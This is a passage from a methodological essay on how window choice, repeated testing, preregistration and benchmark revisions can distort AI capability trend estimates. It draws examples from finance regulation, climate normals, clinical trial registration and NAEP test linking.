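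Firefly numbers seem to rise and fall in a cycle of about six years, so a short window may cover only the years of decline. Bahlai and colleagues define the *stability time* as the shortest length at which at least 95% of windows have slopes within one standard deviation of the full record's slope. For the fireflies it was seven years. Of the 21 windows of seven years or longer, only three had a significant slope. A straight line also tended to fit shorter windows better, so the most misleading slopes could appear to be the best supported.

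Part of that false confidence comes from the regression treating each year's six counts, taken from different plots, as independent. The plots share the same weather, so four years of data contain much less information about a trend than 24 independent observations would. An AI trend would have the same problem if an analyst entered eight runs of one model as eight data points.

Bahlai and colleagues acknowledge that their method treats the longest available record as the truth. That assumption is reasonable for fireflies that show no long-term trend, but poor in an argument about acceleration. If AI progress did speed up in 2024, the slope since 2019 averages the old and new rates, and the algorithm would count every correct estimate of the new rate as misleading.

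### Can a display hide the right window?

Del Giudice and Gangestad (2021), in *A Traveler's Guide to the Multiverse*, warn that a display of many analyses can be worse than a single good analysis. Suppose a study involves five decisions with two options each, and one option is clearly better every time. Only one of the 32 possible analyses, or 3%, makes every choice correctly. With three options per decision, the share falls to 0.4%. The median of all the results is then a poor guide to the right one, but the number of analyses makes the display look thorough.

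Simonsohn and colleagues had already advised researchers to leave out analyses that are "unambiguously inferior". Del Giudice and Gangestad agree, but they found that published studies rarely explained why the options they included were equally good. They recommend combining analyses only when there is good reason to expect that they measure the same thing about equally well. If this is unclear, the researcher should call the display of results exploratory.

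The METR grid contains examples of each problem. The choice between starting with the March or the November version of GPT-4 is nearly arbitrary, so both belong in the grid. The window from o3 onwards has only three models, so its doubling time of 158 days should count less than the 131 days from all seven. Windows that start with GPT-4o arguably measure something different, because they give so much weight to the arrival of reasoning models. The median of the 14 doubling times is about 108 days, but it is a poor summary of the trend because adding more start dates in 2025 would change it.

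These are good reasons to limit a grid and label its parts, but not to go back to one window. If the analyst sets the limits after seeing the slopes, the limits can also be a product of searching. A minimum number of models per window is one rule that doesn't depend on the results.

### Testing again as new data arrive

So far, the analyst has changed the window while the data stayed the same. A safety team that tests for a change every quarter keeps adding data, and its chance of at least one false alarm grows with each test. Vera-Valdés corrected for a similar accumulation of false alarms in the temperature record. If nothing has changed, five independent tests at the 5% level give at least one false alarm 1 − 0.95⁵ = 23% of the time. The risk is lower if each test uses all the data so far, because the tests then overlap. For an average recalculated and tested after each of five equal batches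 of data, it is about 14%.

*Error spending* spreads the 5% over the whole series of tests. Before the first test, the team chooses a rule for how much of the 5% it may have used by the time it has a given share of the planned information. The information in an estimate is one divided by its squared standard error. For a trend in evenly spaced data, it grows roughly with the cube of the number of observations, so halfway through the period the team has about an eighth of the final information.

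Suppose a team records a metric every month for two years, tests its trend every six months, and divides the total allowed false-positive probability among the tests in proportion to the information each one adds.

| Month | Share of final information | Budget used so far | Threshold in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1.5% | 0.08% | 3.4 |
| 12 | 12% | 0.6% | 2.8 |
| 18 | 42% | 2.1% | 2.4 |
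| 24 | 100% | 5% | 2.2 |

These thresholds use only the new part of the budget for each test. Software that accounts for the overlap between tests can lower the later thresholds slightly. An early alarm requires a very large change, while the final threshold is only slightly above the usual 1.96. The team can also add or move a test, as long as the results so far don't influence the timing, but it has to decide in advance how much data it will collect in total.

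A *confidence sequence* doesn't need a planned end. An ordinary 95% interval has a 95% chance of containing the true slope at one chosen time. With a confidence sequence, there is at least a 95% chance that the intervals contain the true slope at every time, however often anyone looks. For a slope with known, normally distributed and independent noise, one version extends on each side of the estimate by

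√((I + r) ln((I + r) / (r α²))) / I,

where I is the information so far, α is 0.05, and r is a constant that the team fixes at the start. The choice of r determines when the interval is most efficient. At its best, it extends about 3.0 standard errors each way, so it is roughly one and a half times as wide as an ordinary interval. This is a reasonable price for a public dashboard that people check whenever they like.

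Both methods assume that the start of the window is fixed and that the measurement stays the same. The guarantee no longer holds if the team moves the start date after a surprising result or replaces the test.

### Which method to use

| Situation | Suitable method | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| The analyst tried a few windows that barely overlap | Bonferroni correction | Too strict when windows overlap |
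| The analyst searched many windows | Simulate the whole search | Needs a realistic noise model |
| The trend seems to bend, and there are at least 12 models with several after the bend | Search for a break with joined lines and simulated thresholds | Often misses moderate changes |
| The trend seems to bend, but there are only two or three later models | Show the grid with the uncertainty of each slope, and wait for more models | Doesn't settle the question |
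| Two models compete to forecast a long series | Rossi and Inoue's or Hansen and Timmermann's test | Less power than a test on all the data |
| The aim is a forecast, and the right window is unclear | Average the forecasts from several start dates | Can't show whether the trend changed |
| People disagree about the start date | Grid or specification curve | Poor windows can hide good ones |
| A team will retest a metric until a set date | Error spending | Needs a planned total amount of data |
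| People will check a metric indefinitely | Confidence sequence | Wider intervals |

Some cases need more than one correction. For example, if a team picked its start date by looking at the chart and then retests the trend every quarter, it can simulate the choice of date and the repeated tests together.

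## Rules and registrations that fix a window beforehand

An analyst who commits to a window before seeing the data doesn't have to correct for having tried several. Financial regulators and meteorologists fix windows in advance, and medical researchers register what a trial will measure, though people in each field have found ways around the rules.

### Investment returns

An investment adviser who can choose the dates can make almost any fund look good, for example by starting the record at a market low. In the United States, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) removed most of this choice with an advertising rule, explained in *Investment Adviser Marketing* (Federal Register, 2021). An advertisement that gives a portfolio's performance must show it over one, five and ten years, with equal prominence. The periods must end no earlier than the most recent calendar year-end. If the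 portfolio is seven years old, the adviser shows one, five and seven years.

An adviser therefore can't advertise only the best of the three periods, or end the five-year and ten-year periods on different dates to make each look better. Other periods may appear, but only alongside the required ones. The SEC also restricts the choice of portfolios, because fixed dates would achieve little if the adviser could pick portfolios freely. Anyone who advertises the results of similar portfolios must include all of them, unless leaving some out improves the results only slightly or not at all.

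The final rule on end dates is less strict than the SEC's first proposal, which required figures up to the "most recent practicable date". Advisers objected that they would have to update their figures all year. Under the final rule, an advertisement in November can use figures that are more than ten months old. If the portfolio has since suffered large losses and newer quarterly figures exist, leaving out those figures could be misleading, so the adviser may have to use them. The SEC's *Marketing Compliance* (2026), a set of staff answers, allows about a month after each year-end to calculate the new figures.

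Private funds are exempt from the fixed periods. Their early returns are often low because of start-up costs, and a five- or ten-year record may not exist yet. Hypothetical performance, such as the return a strategy would have earned in the past, is also exempt, but the adviser must explain its assumptions and risks to an audience able to judge them. According to the Federal Register release, an adviser that generated dozens of other results with different assumptions is expected to disclose this. Since March 2025, SEC staff have also accepted a single, clearly disclosed period for the return on part of a portfolio, if the whole portfolio's returns appear at least as prominently and cover that period.

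In the UK, the Financial Conduct Authority's handbook section *COBS 4.6 Past, simulated past and future performance (non-MiFID provisions)* requires a firm that shows past performance to retail customers to cover the preceding five years, or the investment's whole life if that is shorter, in complete 12-month periods. For some funds, the guidance recommends a table of five separate annual returns, the last ending with the latest full quarter before the firm first issues the promotion. A firm therefore can't use a 17-month window that starts at a market low. It may still go back further than five years, so a firm with better older results can include them.

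Since April 2026, the FCA's *DISC 7.1 General* has required a ten-year window, or the product's whole life if shorter, in the summaries of a broad class of retail products that includes many funds, so the UK window is no longer five years for everything. The window must end no more than 60 days before the firm prepares or updates the summary.

Suppose a fund returned 5% a year for nine years, 30% in the tenth, and then 5% again. The table compares the annualised returns used in the US with the five separate yearly returns used in the UK.

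| Date of advertisement | US, one year | US, five years | US, ten years | UK, five separate years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After the good year | 30% | 9.6% | 7.3% | 5, 5, 5, 5, 30 |
| One year later | 5% | 9.6% | 7.3% | 5, 5, 5, 30, 5 |

The three US windows end on the same date, so one good final year raises the returns for all of them, and their agreement is weaker evidence of skill than it appears. The UK table makes it obvious when a single year was responsible, but it omits everything before the last five years. Neither rule stops a firm from advertising only after good years.

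### Two baselines for the climate

Meteorologists compare current conditions with a *normal*, an average over a fixed period of at least 30 years. The World Meteorological Organization (WMO) uses a standard normal, which currently covers 1991–2020 and moves forward every ten years, and keeps 1961–1990 as the reference period for assessing long-term climate change. Its congress adopted both definitions in 2015, according to a WMO circular (2021). Under the earlier rule, standard periods did not overlap, so 1961–1990 would have remained the standard until the end of 2020.

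WMO (2017) explains in its guidelines that people use climate normals both to predict the weather at a given place and as a benchmark for long-term change, and that these purposes conflict when the climate is warming. A recent average gives better predictions, but a stable one is a better benchmark because changing the baseline could turn an "above average" year into a "below average" one. Updating the standard normal every year would give the best predictions, but the WMO judged this impractical for many countries.

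The 30-year length is largely a historical accident, because only 30 years of data were available when the WMO first made its recommendation. For most averages, 10 to 12 years would predict about as well. An arbitrary length can still prevent people from selecting a window to suit the data, as long as they settled on it before the data existed.

The midpoints of the 1961–1990 and 1991–2020 baselines are 30 years apart, so at a warming rate of about 0.18 °C per decade, the later period is roughly half a degree warmer. A year 0.3 °C above the later average would be about 0.8 °C above the earlier one. Fixed periods prevent a writer from searching for an unusually cold baseline to make the present look extreme, or a warm one to make it look ordinary. The writer can still pick whichever of the two official baselines suits the argument, so the WMO strongly recommends stating prominently which normal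 is used. A third baseline can also confuse readers. Stockholm University's *Revised definition of the climatological normal* points out that the goal of limiting warming to 1.5 degrees refers to 1850–1900.

These baselines don't protect a trend estimate from the choice of window, because subtracting a different average moves every value by the same amount and leaves the slope unchanged. Throughout the argument over the supposed pause in warming, climate scientists had agreed baselines but no agreed start date for the trend.

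### Heart trials before and after registration

Medical researchers register a trial by entering its plan in a public database. The plan names a *primary outcome*, the main result by which they will judge the treatment. Without one, they could measure many outcomes and present the most favourable as the main result, much as an analyst can try many windows and publish the one with the steepest trend.

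*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large trials of drugs or dietary supplements for heart disease, funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on the primary outcome, compared with 2 of the 25 (8%) published from 2000 onwards. All of the later trials and none of the earlier ones had been registered on ClinicalTrials.gov before publication.

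The difference is too large to be plausible as chance (p = 0.0005), but registration and publication date coincide perfectly, so any other change around 2000 could also explain it. Kaplan and Irvin considered several:

- **Tougher comparisons.** New drugs might have had to beat effective treatments instead of placebos. But 60% of the earlier trials used a placebo, and so did 64% of the later ones.
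- **Industry money.** Companies supported 23 of the 25 later trials, but that should have produced more favourable results.
- **Unpublished failures.** Hiding disappointing trials would raise the success rate, and large trials of this kind nearly always reach publication anyway.
- **Fewer good drugs.** Nearly all the trials tested treatments that already had some evidence behind them.
- **Better ordinary care.** If patients do well anyway, a new treatment has less room to help. Kaplan and Irvin accept this as a possible alternative.
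- **More involvement by the institute.** It took a direct part in nearly 80% of the later trials, whereas outside researchers had initiated most of the earlier ones.

No trial in the paper's sample came out between 1996 and 2000, so any dividing line in that gap gives the same result. The split at 2000 is therefore not the product of a search among dates. The earlier group also shows no clear sign of a slow decline. Treatments succeeded in 7 of 13 trials published before 1990 and in 10 of 17 published from 1990 to 1996. If ordinary care had gradually made benefits harder to find, the second success rate should have been lower, although the numbers are small and a sudden change in the late 1990s remains possible.

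The success rate fell at least as much among trials whose primary outcome was death or a clinical event such as a heart attack, from 7 of 14 before 2000 to 1 of 21 afterwards. This counts against another possible explanation for the drop, that earlier trials more often measured indirect outcomes, such as blood pressure or the width of an artery, which are easier to improve than survival.

The later trials' other results are the best evidence for registration. Twelve of the 25 found a significant benefit on some cardiovascular outcome that was not the primary one. If the researchers had been free to report that outcome as the main result, the success rate might have been similar to the earlier one. However, "registered" here means registered before publication. Eighteen of the 25 trials first received funding before 2000, so many probably registered after they had begun.

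Kaplan and Irvin do not claim that registration caused the drop. It probably contributed, but nobody can tell from this sample how much. The 8% may also be unusually low. In a broader collection of very large trials, *Agreement Between Mega-Trials and Smaller Trials* found that 33 of 120 significantly favoured the treatment on the primary outcome.

### Changes that nobody declared

A registration has little effect if researchers can ignore it unnoticed. *COMPare* (Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues, 2019) checked every trial that five leading medical journals published over six weeks in late 2015, comparing each article with the plan made before the trial began. It counted a changed outcome as correctly reported if the article disclosed the change.

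Of the 67 trials, 58 had at least one undeclared discrepancy. Authors reported 76% of the planned primary outcomes correctly and 55% of the secondary ones. They also added 365 outcomes, more than five per trial, without saying that these were new. All five journals had endorsed CONSORT, a reporting standard that requires authors to declare such changes.

Goldacre and colleagues sent the journals a correction letter for each of the 58 trials. The journals published 23 of the letters, and two journals rejected every letter they received. Checking each trial took one to seven hours, which helps explain why few readers do it.

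These figures measure undeclared changes rather than bias, because COMPare did not judge whether a change made a treatment look better. Some changes were probably harmless. An earlier review, cited by Goldacre and colleagues, found eight studies on this question. Switching favoured statistically significant outcomes in about half the trials.

Choosing when to measure an outcome is the closest parallel to choosing a trend window. In one trial, researchers reported depression and anxiety at the start and after 3, 6, 9, 12, 18 and 24 months, without having specified any of those times beforehand. They objected to COMPare counting each time as a separate outcome. In a second paper, on researchers' replies to the letters, Goldacre and colleagues defend the practice as what CONSORT requires. Results at neighbouring times are related, like the slopes of overlapping windows, so counting each time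 separately overstates the problem. But an author can still choose whether to emphasise month 9 or month 18, and the reader can't see that choice.

### When the data already exist

Most AI trends start with scores that are already public. An analyst who registers "the trend from 2024" after studying METR's chart knows roughly what slope it will give, so the registration proves very little.

One remedy is to register the analysis before the data exist. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, 2026) develops this approach for researchers who use language models to label data. With a model that is already released, a researcher can keep rewording the instructions until the labels support the desired conclusion. Under the paper's protocol, the researcher registers the whole procedure and then runs it on the first eligible model released afterwards.

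Thomas and colleagues tested the protocol on two tasks in which any effect would be false. In one, models judged whether peer reviews from 2020 were AI-generated, when almost certainly none were. In the other, models judged which of two days in a food diary had fewer calories, with the second day lower about half the time. The team tried 11 combinations of instructions and settings on 20 models. When a combination produced a false effect on one model, it failed to do so on the next in about 73% of cases, so the protocol reduces false results but does not eliminate them. The team also registered their own experiment in March 2026. Of seven combinations that had produced a false effect on the previous model, six did not produce one on Grok 4.20, the first eligible new model.

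For a trend, waiting for the next model only partly solves the problem, because the old scores stay in the window. If the window holds seven evenly spaced models and five of their scores were already known at registration, those five have 58% of the total absolute weight in the slope, and the first alone has 25%. If the analyst chose the start date because the first score was unusually low, that score will still make the line too steep.

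The analyst can instead register a forecast from the old data and compare it with later models. This test is demanding, and the line through METR's horizons from GPT-4o onwards failed it. A slope estimated entirely from new models is even cleaner but takes a long time to get. If a new frontier model comes out every three months, the tenth arrives 27 months after the first.

*Blinded analysis* can help when the scores exist but the analyst hasn't seen them. A colleague adds a secret, random bend to the series, and the analyst uses the altered data to choose the start date, the breakpoint and the treatment of outliers. The analyst writes down these choices before receiving the real scores. Because the bend hides the true slope, the analyst can't tell which choices would make the real trend steeper. A company could do this with unpublished results, but it wouldn't work for METR's horizons, which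 people in the field have already seen.

Some of the researchers whom COMPare criticised made a similar argument. The team behind a trial of blood pressure drugs replied that it had fixed its outcomes before *unblinding*, when researchers learn which patients received which treatment. Changing outcomes before unblinding is a much smaller fault than changing them afterwards, because the main opportunity to pick a favourable result comes after unblinding. But readers can tell the two apart only if researchers declare each change and its date. The team had registered different outcomes in February and July 2015, and neither set matched its protocol from June.

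### Vague, outdated and amended registrations

A loosely worded registration lets the analyst choose the window later. For example, "the trend in frontier models starting with GPT-4" could start from either of the two versions of GPT-4 that METR measured. The doubling time is 131 days from one and 104 days from the other.

Thomas and colleagues suggest a good test of wording, which is whether an outsider could tell if a given new release qualifies. In their template, researchers name the eligible model families, set measurable conditions such as a maximum price or a minimum benchmark score, and state what will happen if a developer introduces an entirely new family or withdraws an old one. Researchers also set the rate of unusable answers above which they must abandon a model and move to the next. For a trend, the equivalent would be a rule for models whose scores are too uncertain to use.

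Even a precise window can become outdated. The 1961–1990 average is now a poor guide to next summer's weather, and a doubling time measured over 2019–2023 is of little use for describing the present. The SEC fixes the lengths of its windows and lets the dates move forward, while the WMO updates one baseline on a schedule and keeps the other fixed. Both set the timetable for changes before the results exist, so nobody can use a change of window to avoid an unwelcome result.

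Sometimes the right response to new information is to break the plan. An analyst who had registered METR's old task suite and refused to switch in January 2026 would have kept a less precise measurement. According to METR, the upper limit of the interval for Claude Opus 4.5 was 4.4 times the central estimate on the old suite and 2.3 times on the new one. The COMPare researchers also departed from their plan, and they declared every change. They had intended to send journals corrected tables, which proved impractical, and they added two outcomes at the end of the study.

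A dated amendment records what changed, when and why, and leaves the original plan visible. It is most convincing if the analyst made the change before seeing the affected results. If that is impossible, the analyst can report the result under both the old and the new rule so that readers can judge how much the change mattered. An extreme example is *When Model Rankings Move Without Model Change* (2026), an audit of how evaluation choices affect the ranking of prediction models. Its log contains 147 amendments, each with a record of how the researchers verified it, and the paper discloses those that affect a hypothesis at the point where it uses them. The log is admirably open, but few readers will read 147 entries to find those that influenced a conclusion. For a trend, a short list of changes to the window, the data and the method would be more useful.

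Registration also takes time. *Reproducibility* (2025), a paper on AI governance, notes that registration can lengthen projects and that researchers find it stressful, although they generally recommend it. The SEC estimated that its fixed periods would take each adviser 35 hours to set up and 28 hours a year to maintain. That would be a modest amount of work for an organisation that already runs expensive evaluations.

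### Registered windows in AI

AI research has been slow to adopt preregistration. *Reproducibility* reported in October 2025 that AI research venues did not require it. Some newer reporting standards ask about it. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) covers tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. To meet the minimum standard, a developer must state which results would have changed its conclusion. For full credit, it must also state whether it registered that interpretation beforehand, either publicly or with a credible third party. Registering with a third party suits companies that can't publish their test plans. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) asks whether a public, timestamped plan existed before the developers finished building the evaluation. These questions concern the design and interpretation of a test, so a developer could answer them well and still choose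 its trend window afterwards.

*Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers represent AI capabilities, comes closer. It registered a year-on-year slope and an outcome measured on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and it lists its deviations from the plan. It also set out in advance how the abstract would describe different possible results, but this did not cover the slope. The timestamp shows that registration came before the paper was posted, but not that it came before the researchers saw the data.

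Manifold's prediction market *What will be the METR time horizon doubling time in 2026?* uses a trend window fixed in advance. It copies a question from an AI Digest survey and concerns METR's frontier models as of December 31, 2026. According to the survey method that a trader quotes, the window covers the 12 months up to the release of a frontier model, and the doubling time comes from a least-squares fit to all the frontier models in that window. The rules also make the forecaster Eli Lifland the judge and limit the help that a model may receive during testing.

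This leaves much less room for choice than a typical published trend, and people bet on it before the results existed. But the window is short. The trader calculated that a window ending with Claude Opus 4.6 would contain seven models and give a doubling time of 3.7 months. If those models were evenly spaced, doubling the last horizon would lower the figure to 3.1 months, and halving it would raise the figure to 4.6. Most of the market's answers cover a range of half a month, so an error in one model's score could easily decide which answer wins.

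The rules also leave some decisions to Lifland, such as whether to count a model released in 2026 but tested by METR after the year ended. The hardest decision is which tests to use. The survey closed on January 25, and METR released its new task suite four days later. The rules already provided for a switch to any clear successor with "comparable difficulty for questions at the same horizon length", but they do not define comparable difficulty, and METR added far longer tasks in November.

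## When the benchmark is revised

Registering a window in advance fixes the dates of a trend but not the test used to measure it. If the test changes partway through the window, some of the apparent trend comes from that change. In the 1980s, a national reading score in the United States dropped, and testers could not tell whether pupils' reading or the test had changed.

### The reading scores of 1986

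The National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP) tests samples of American pupils and compares their scores with those from earlier years. Beaton, Ferris and colleagues reported in *The NAEP 1985-86 Reading Anomaly* (1988) that reading scores in 1986 fell substantially among 9- and 17-year-olds but rose slightly among 13-year-olds. National reading ability rarely changes much in two years, and it is hard to think of a cause that would harm pupils of 9 and 17 but spare those of 13. According to Rothman's *Drop in Scores On Reading Test Baffles Experts* (1988), this was apparently the first such result in NAEP's 18-year history. NAEP delayed the results and eventually reported them without comparing them with earlier years.

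The test had changed in several ways at once. *The 1986 NAEP Design* (Messick, 1985) lists a new definition of the age groups, a single testing period in spring instead of three points in the school year, and the inclusion of four subjects. According to *NAEP's 'Anomaly' Blamed on Changes In Test's Design* (Rothman, 1988), an expert panel blamed the drop on changes like these and suggested that they had hurt weaker pupils most, but one member, Jeanne Chall of Harvard, argued that the decline was real. The existing data couldn't settle the disagreement, because every pupil tested in 1984 had taken the old format and every pupil tested in 1986 the new one.

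NAEP therefore used both formats in 1988, according to *The Effect of Changes in the National Assessment* (Zwick, Beaton and colleagues, 1990). Some randomly chosen pupils took the test in the 1984 format and others in the 1986 format, so a difference between the two groups could only come from the format or from chance. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the average fell from 290 in 1984 to 280 in 1986, and that in 1988 the old format gave 289 and the new one 282. The new format then lowers scores by 7 points, which explains 7 of the 10 points lost in 1986. The real change from 1984 to 1988, measured in the old format, is a loss of 1 point.

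In the experiment, the format explained much of the drop, even though many of the questions were the same. A question can become harder when it comes later in a booklet or follows different material.

NAEP afterwards ran two assessments. The long-term trend assessment kept the old procedures, while the main assessment could change with the school curriculum. The long-term reading trend skips from 1984 to 1988, omitting 1986. When NAEP modernised the long-term assessment in 2004, it again gave the old and new formats to separate random samples in the same year.

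A drawback of keeping two series is that people can choose between them. Mother Jones' *Is Our Kids Learning, Revisited* describes two writers who disagreed about whether reading had improved. One used younger pupils' long-term scores since the mid-1970s, which showed significant progress, and the other used the main assessment of 8th graders since 2002. Their data differed in test, age group and window.

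### A virology test that reversed two models

Running both versions on the same models is the equivalent of NAEP's experiment. Anthropic did this on a small scale in September 2026, in the system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, the report on capabilities and safety that accompanied the models. Anthropic had updated its version of the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of multiple-choice questions with images, to support newer models' settings for thinking and effort.

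| Model | Old version | New version | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.59 | 0.55 | −0.04 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 0.56 | 0.59 | +0.03 |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | | 0.58 | |

The lead passed from Opus 5 to Mythos 5 when the benchmark was revised. Comparing Mythos 5's score on the old version with Mythos 5.1's score on the new one gives a gain of 0.02, but when both are scored on the new version, Mythos 5.1 is 0.01 lower.

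*Linking* means putting scores from two versions on one scale. The simplest way is to add the average shift in score among the *common models*, those tested on both versions. The average shift is only −0.005, which puts Mythos 5.1 at 0.585 on the old scale. But linking through Opus 5 alone would give 0.62, higher than both older models' scores, and linking through Mythos 5 alone would give 0.55, lower than both.

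Anthropic judges that the two versions are equivalent and that the differences don't reflect a meaningful difference in risk. The second judgement is well supported, whatever the order of the models, because every score in the table is more than double the experts' average of 0.221, the level Anthropic treats as notable. The evidence for equivalence is much weaker. If these two shifts were the only evidence, the 95% interval around their average would extend 0.44 in each direction, about as far as the scores are from zero and one. Ordinary variation between runs could explain the reversal, but so could new settings that help one model and hinder another.

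### Linking through common questions

If a revision keeps some questions unchanged, an analyst with question-by-question results can compare models on those alone. Suppose 400 questions are kept, and an old model answered 45% of them correctly while a new model answers 57%. The gain on these questions is 12 points, regardless of how hard the other questions are. Its precision depends on how often only one of the two models answers correctly. If only the new model was right on 88 questions and only the old model was right on 40, the standard error is 2.8 points. The analyst can also use the shared questions to place the difficulty of the added questions on the old scale.

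Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a test of expert knowledge and reasoning, had 3,000 questions in an early version of its paper, 2,700 in a later preview, and 2,500 in a later version of the paper (*Humanity's Last Exam*, 2025). Scale Labs still publishes a leaderboard for the preview. In February 2026, researchers at Alibaba published their own checked revision, *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026). In October 2026, Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, replaced HLE with the refined version, HLE-Diamond. According to the firm's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, HLE-Diamond has 1,000 questions, half on reasoning and half on knowledge.

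The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5* reported that Claude Opus 5 scored 53% on HLE. Its successor, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 68% on HLE-Diamond. The 15-point difference is not an estimate of progress, because both the model and the questions changed, and the two scores are not enough to separate their effects.

Common questions can also mislead in at least three ways:

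- **Context.** NAEP reused questions whose difficulty changed with the format. In an AI test, a new prompt, time limit or set of tools can have the same effect.
- **Corrected answers.** Suppose 10% of the official answers are wrong, so that a model that knows the right answers to those questions gets no credit for them. Correcting the errors raises a score of 45% to 50% and a score of 81% to 90%. The better model gains more, and the slope of the raw scores rises by 11%. Subtracting the same number of points from every new score wouldn't remove this.
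- **Selection.** Designers often delete questions that current models answer correctly. If they delete every question that the leading model got right in one run, its recorded score on the rest is zero, but a second run might give 15%. An analyst who keeps the zero will overstate the next model's gain by 15 points. Rerunning the old model on the surviving questions avoids the error.

### One scale for many tests

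Item response models, which testers developed for school examinations, estimate each test's difficulty and each test-taker's ability together. Ho and colleagues' capability index works this way, with an expected score of σ(α(C − D)) for a model of capability C on a test of difficulty D.

Suppose two tests both have α equal to 1, and the old test's difficulty is set at 0. A model that scores 73% on the old test has a capability of 1.0. If the same model scores 38% on the new test, the new test's difficulty must be 1.5. A later model that scores 62% on the new test then has a capability of 2.0, and would have scored about 88% on the old one. Comparing the raw scores, 73% and then 62%, would have made this improvement look like a decline.

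The scale has no natural zero or unit. Adding the same number to every capability and difficulty leaves the predictions unchanged, and so does stretching the scale and adjusting α to compensate. Ho and colleagues therefore fix the difficulty of one benchmark, WinoGrande, at 0 and its slope at 1. Without a fixed reference like this, an analyst could not compare a fit made in March with one made in June.

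Such a model also needs scores that aren't near the bottom or top of a benchmark's scale. Ho and colleagues suspect that they overestimate the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because hardly any model does well on them yet. They use one average score per benchmark, so splitting a benchmark into two similar halves would double its weight. They also assume that one number describes each model, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 does better than predicted on a coding benchmark, and several Claude models do worse than predicted on one that uses images. If an index replaced image tests with coding tests, Claude models would appear to improve relative to others even if no model had changed.

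A common scale doesn't prevent false accelerations either. When Ho and colleagues simulated steady progress and searched the linked scores for a breakpoint, they found an acceleration in 38% of cases on average (range 14% to 54%). Using the same search on real data, they found a breakpoint in April 2024 with a slope ratio of 1.95, just below their threshold of 2.

### Chaining versions together

The baskets of goods used in price and output indices keep changing. Statisticians price the old and new baskets in the same month, measure growth within each, and multiply the growth factors, so the price difference between the baskets doesn't affect the index. If the old basket rises from 100 to 110 by December, and the new one costs 200 in December and 206 a year later, the chained index is 110 × 1.03, or 113.3.

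The Intelligence Index from Artificial Analysis, a weighted average of several benchmarks, went through nine versions between January and November 2026. The Decoder reported scores on version 4.0 in *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 costs twice as much* and later published scores on version 4.1. Artificial Analysis (2026) gave the new score for Opus 5 when it released version 4.1.1.

| Model | Version 4.0 | Version 4.1 | Version 4.1.1 |
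|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | about 61 | 56 | |
| Claude Fable 5 | 64.9 | 60 | |
| Claude Opus 5 | | 61 | 63 |

A reader who noted the leading score each time would have seen 64.9, then 61, then 63. Both the fall and the rise came from the new version. Chaining uses only comparisons within a version. Opus 5 leads Fable 5 by 1 point, so chaining puts Opus 5 at 65.9 on the version 4.0 scale. Two models scored on both versions fell by about 5 points, which suggests that a constant shift is adequate near the top of this range.

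Even the minor update to 4.1.1 mattered for a close comparison. Artificial Analysis replaced the AI models that grade some of the answers and updated one benchmark. Opus 5's score rose by 2 points, twice its lead over Fable 5.

Chaining two versions of a benchmark requires a rule for carrying growth across the join, and the choice of rule can affect the result more than the data do. The Decoder's *New Artificial Analysis benchmark shows OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google locked* reported that the top score dropped from 73 to 50 when version 4.0 replaced version 3.0. By June, Fable 5 had reached 64.9 on the new version. If one model had earned both the 73 and the 50, Fable 5's score would convert to 88 on the old scale by carrying over the gain in points, 95 by carrying over the ratio, and 83 by carrying over the gain in log-odds. Ratios suit prices, which have a true zero, but they suit a bounded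 score badly because a few more good models would take the chained index above 100.

Common models should cover a range of scores, as the change to version 5 shows. On version 4.3, the best open-weight model, one that anyone can download, was 3 points behind the leader. On version 5, the gap was 12 points, according to IT之家's *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线*, which counts as open-weight a model whose weights were due a few days later. The Chinese news site attributes the wider gap to private questions and a heavier weight on agent tasks. If so, leading models and open models need different shifts, and a link based only on the leaders would misplace the other models.

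Errors also accumulate along a chain. If each join has an independent standard error of 2 points, the eight joins between nine versions give a combined standard error of 5.7 points.

### Linking error in the slope

An error in one score affects one observation. An error in a link moves every score on the new version in the same direction, so the errors can't cancel. Call the linking error λ. The resulting error in the slope is λ times the sum of the weights of all the new scores. For n evenly spaced models with the change of version halfway through, this is

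3nλ / (2(n² − 1)) per step,

or roughly 1.5λ/n. If the window has length T, each step lasts about T/n, so the error per unit of time is about 1.5λ/T. The number of models has cancelled out.

With ten models, a linking error changes the slope nearly three times as much as an equal error in the last score. In the quarterly series with a true doubling time of 5 months, a link that is wrong by half a doubling changes the estimate to 4.4 or 5.7 months, depending on the direction of the error.

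Averaging over more common models reduces λ. The table gives the slope's standard error, in doublings per year, for a 27-month window and a true slope of 2.4. Each score has noise of half a doubling, and the shift between versions also varies by half a doubling from model to model. The last column is for a fit without a link, which lets the line jump by any amount when the version changes.

| Models in trend | One common model | Four common models | Nine common models | Exact link | No link, jump allowed |
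|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.37 | 0.27 | 0.24 | 0.22 | 0.45 |
| 20 | 0.36 | 0.23 | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.33 |
| 40 | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.24 |

If only one model has been tested on both versions, quadrupling the number of models in the trend hardly improves the estimate. Testing eight more models on both versions helps far more than adding thirty tested on only one. With 20 or more models, linking the versions through a single model is worse than not linking them, because the slopes within each version are already more reliable than the link. But the fit with a jump can't separate the effect of a new test from a real leap in capability in the same month, and it assumes that equal progress produces equal gains on both versions.

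If that last assumption is wrong, the problem is worse for claims of acceleration. Suppose the same progress produces 10% larger gains on the new version. If the breakpoint falls at the change of version, the slope ratio will be 10% too high. Adding more models on either side will make the estimate more precise but won't remove this bias.

### How many models to test on both versions

Five models scored on both versions of the benchmark are a sensible minimum for a short AI trend, and ten are better when someone intends to claim an acceleration. With two models, the 95% interval for the average shift between versions extends nine standard deviations of the shifts in each direction. It extends 1.2 standard deviations with five models and 0.7 with ten. METR had 14 such models when it changed its task suite.

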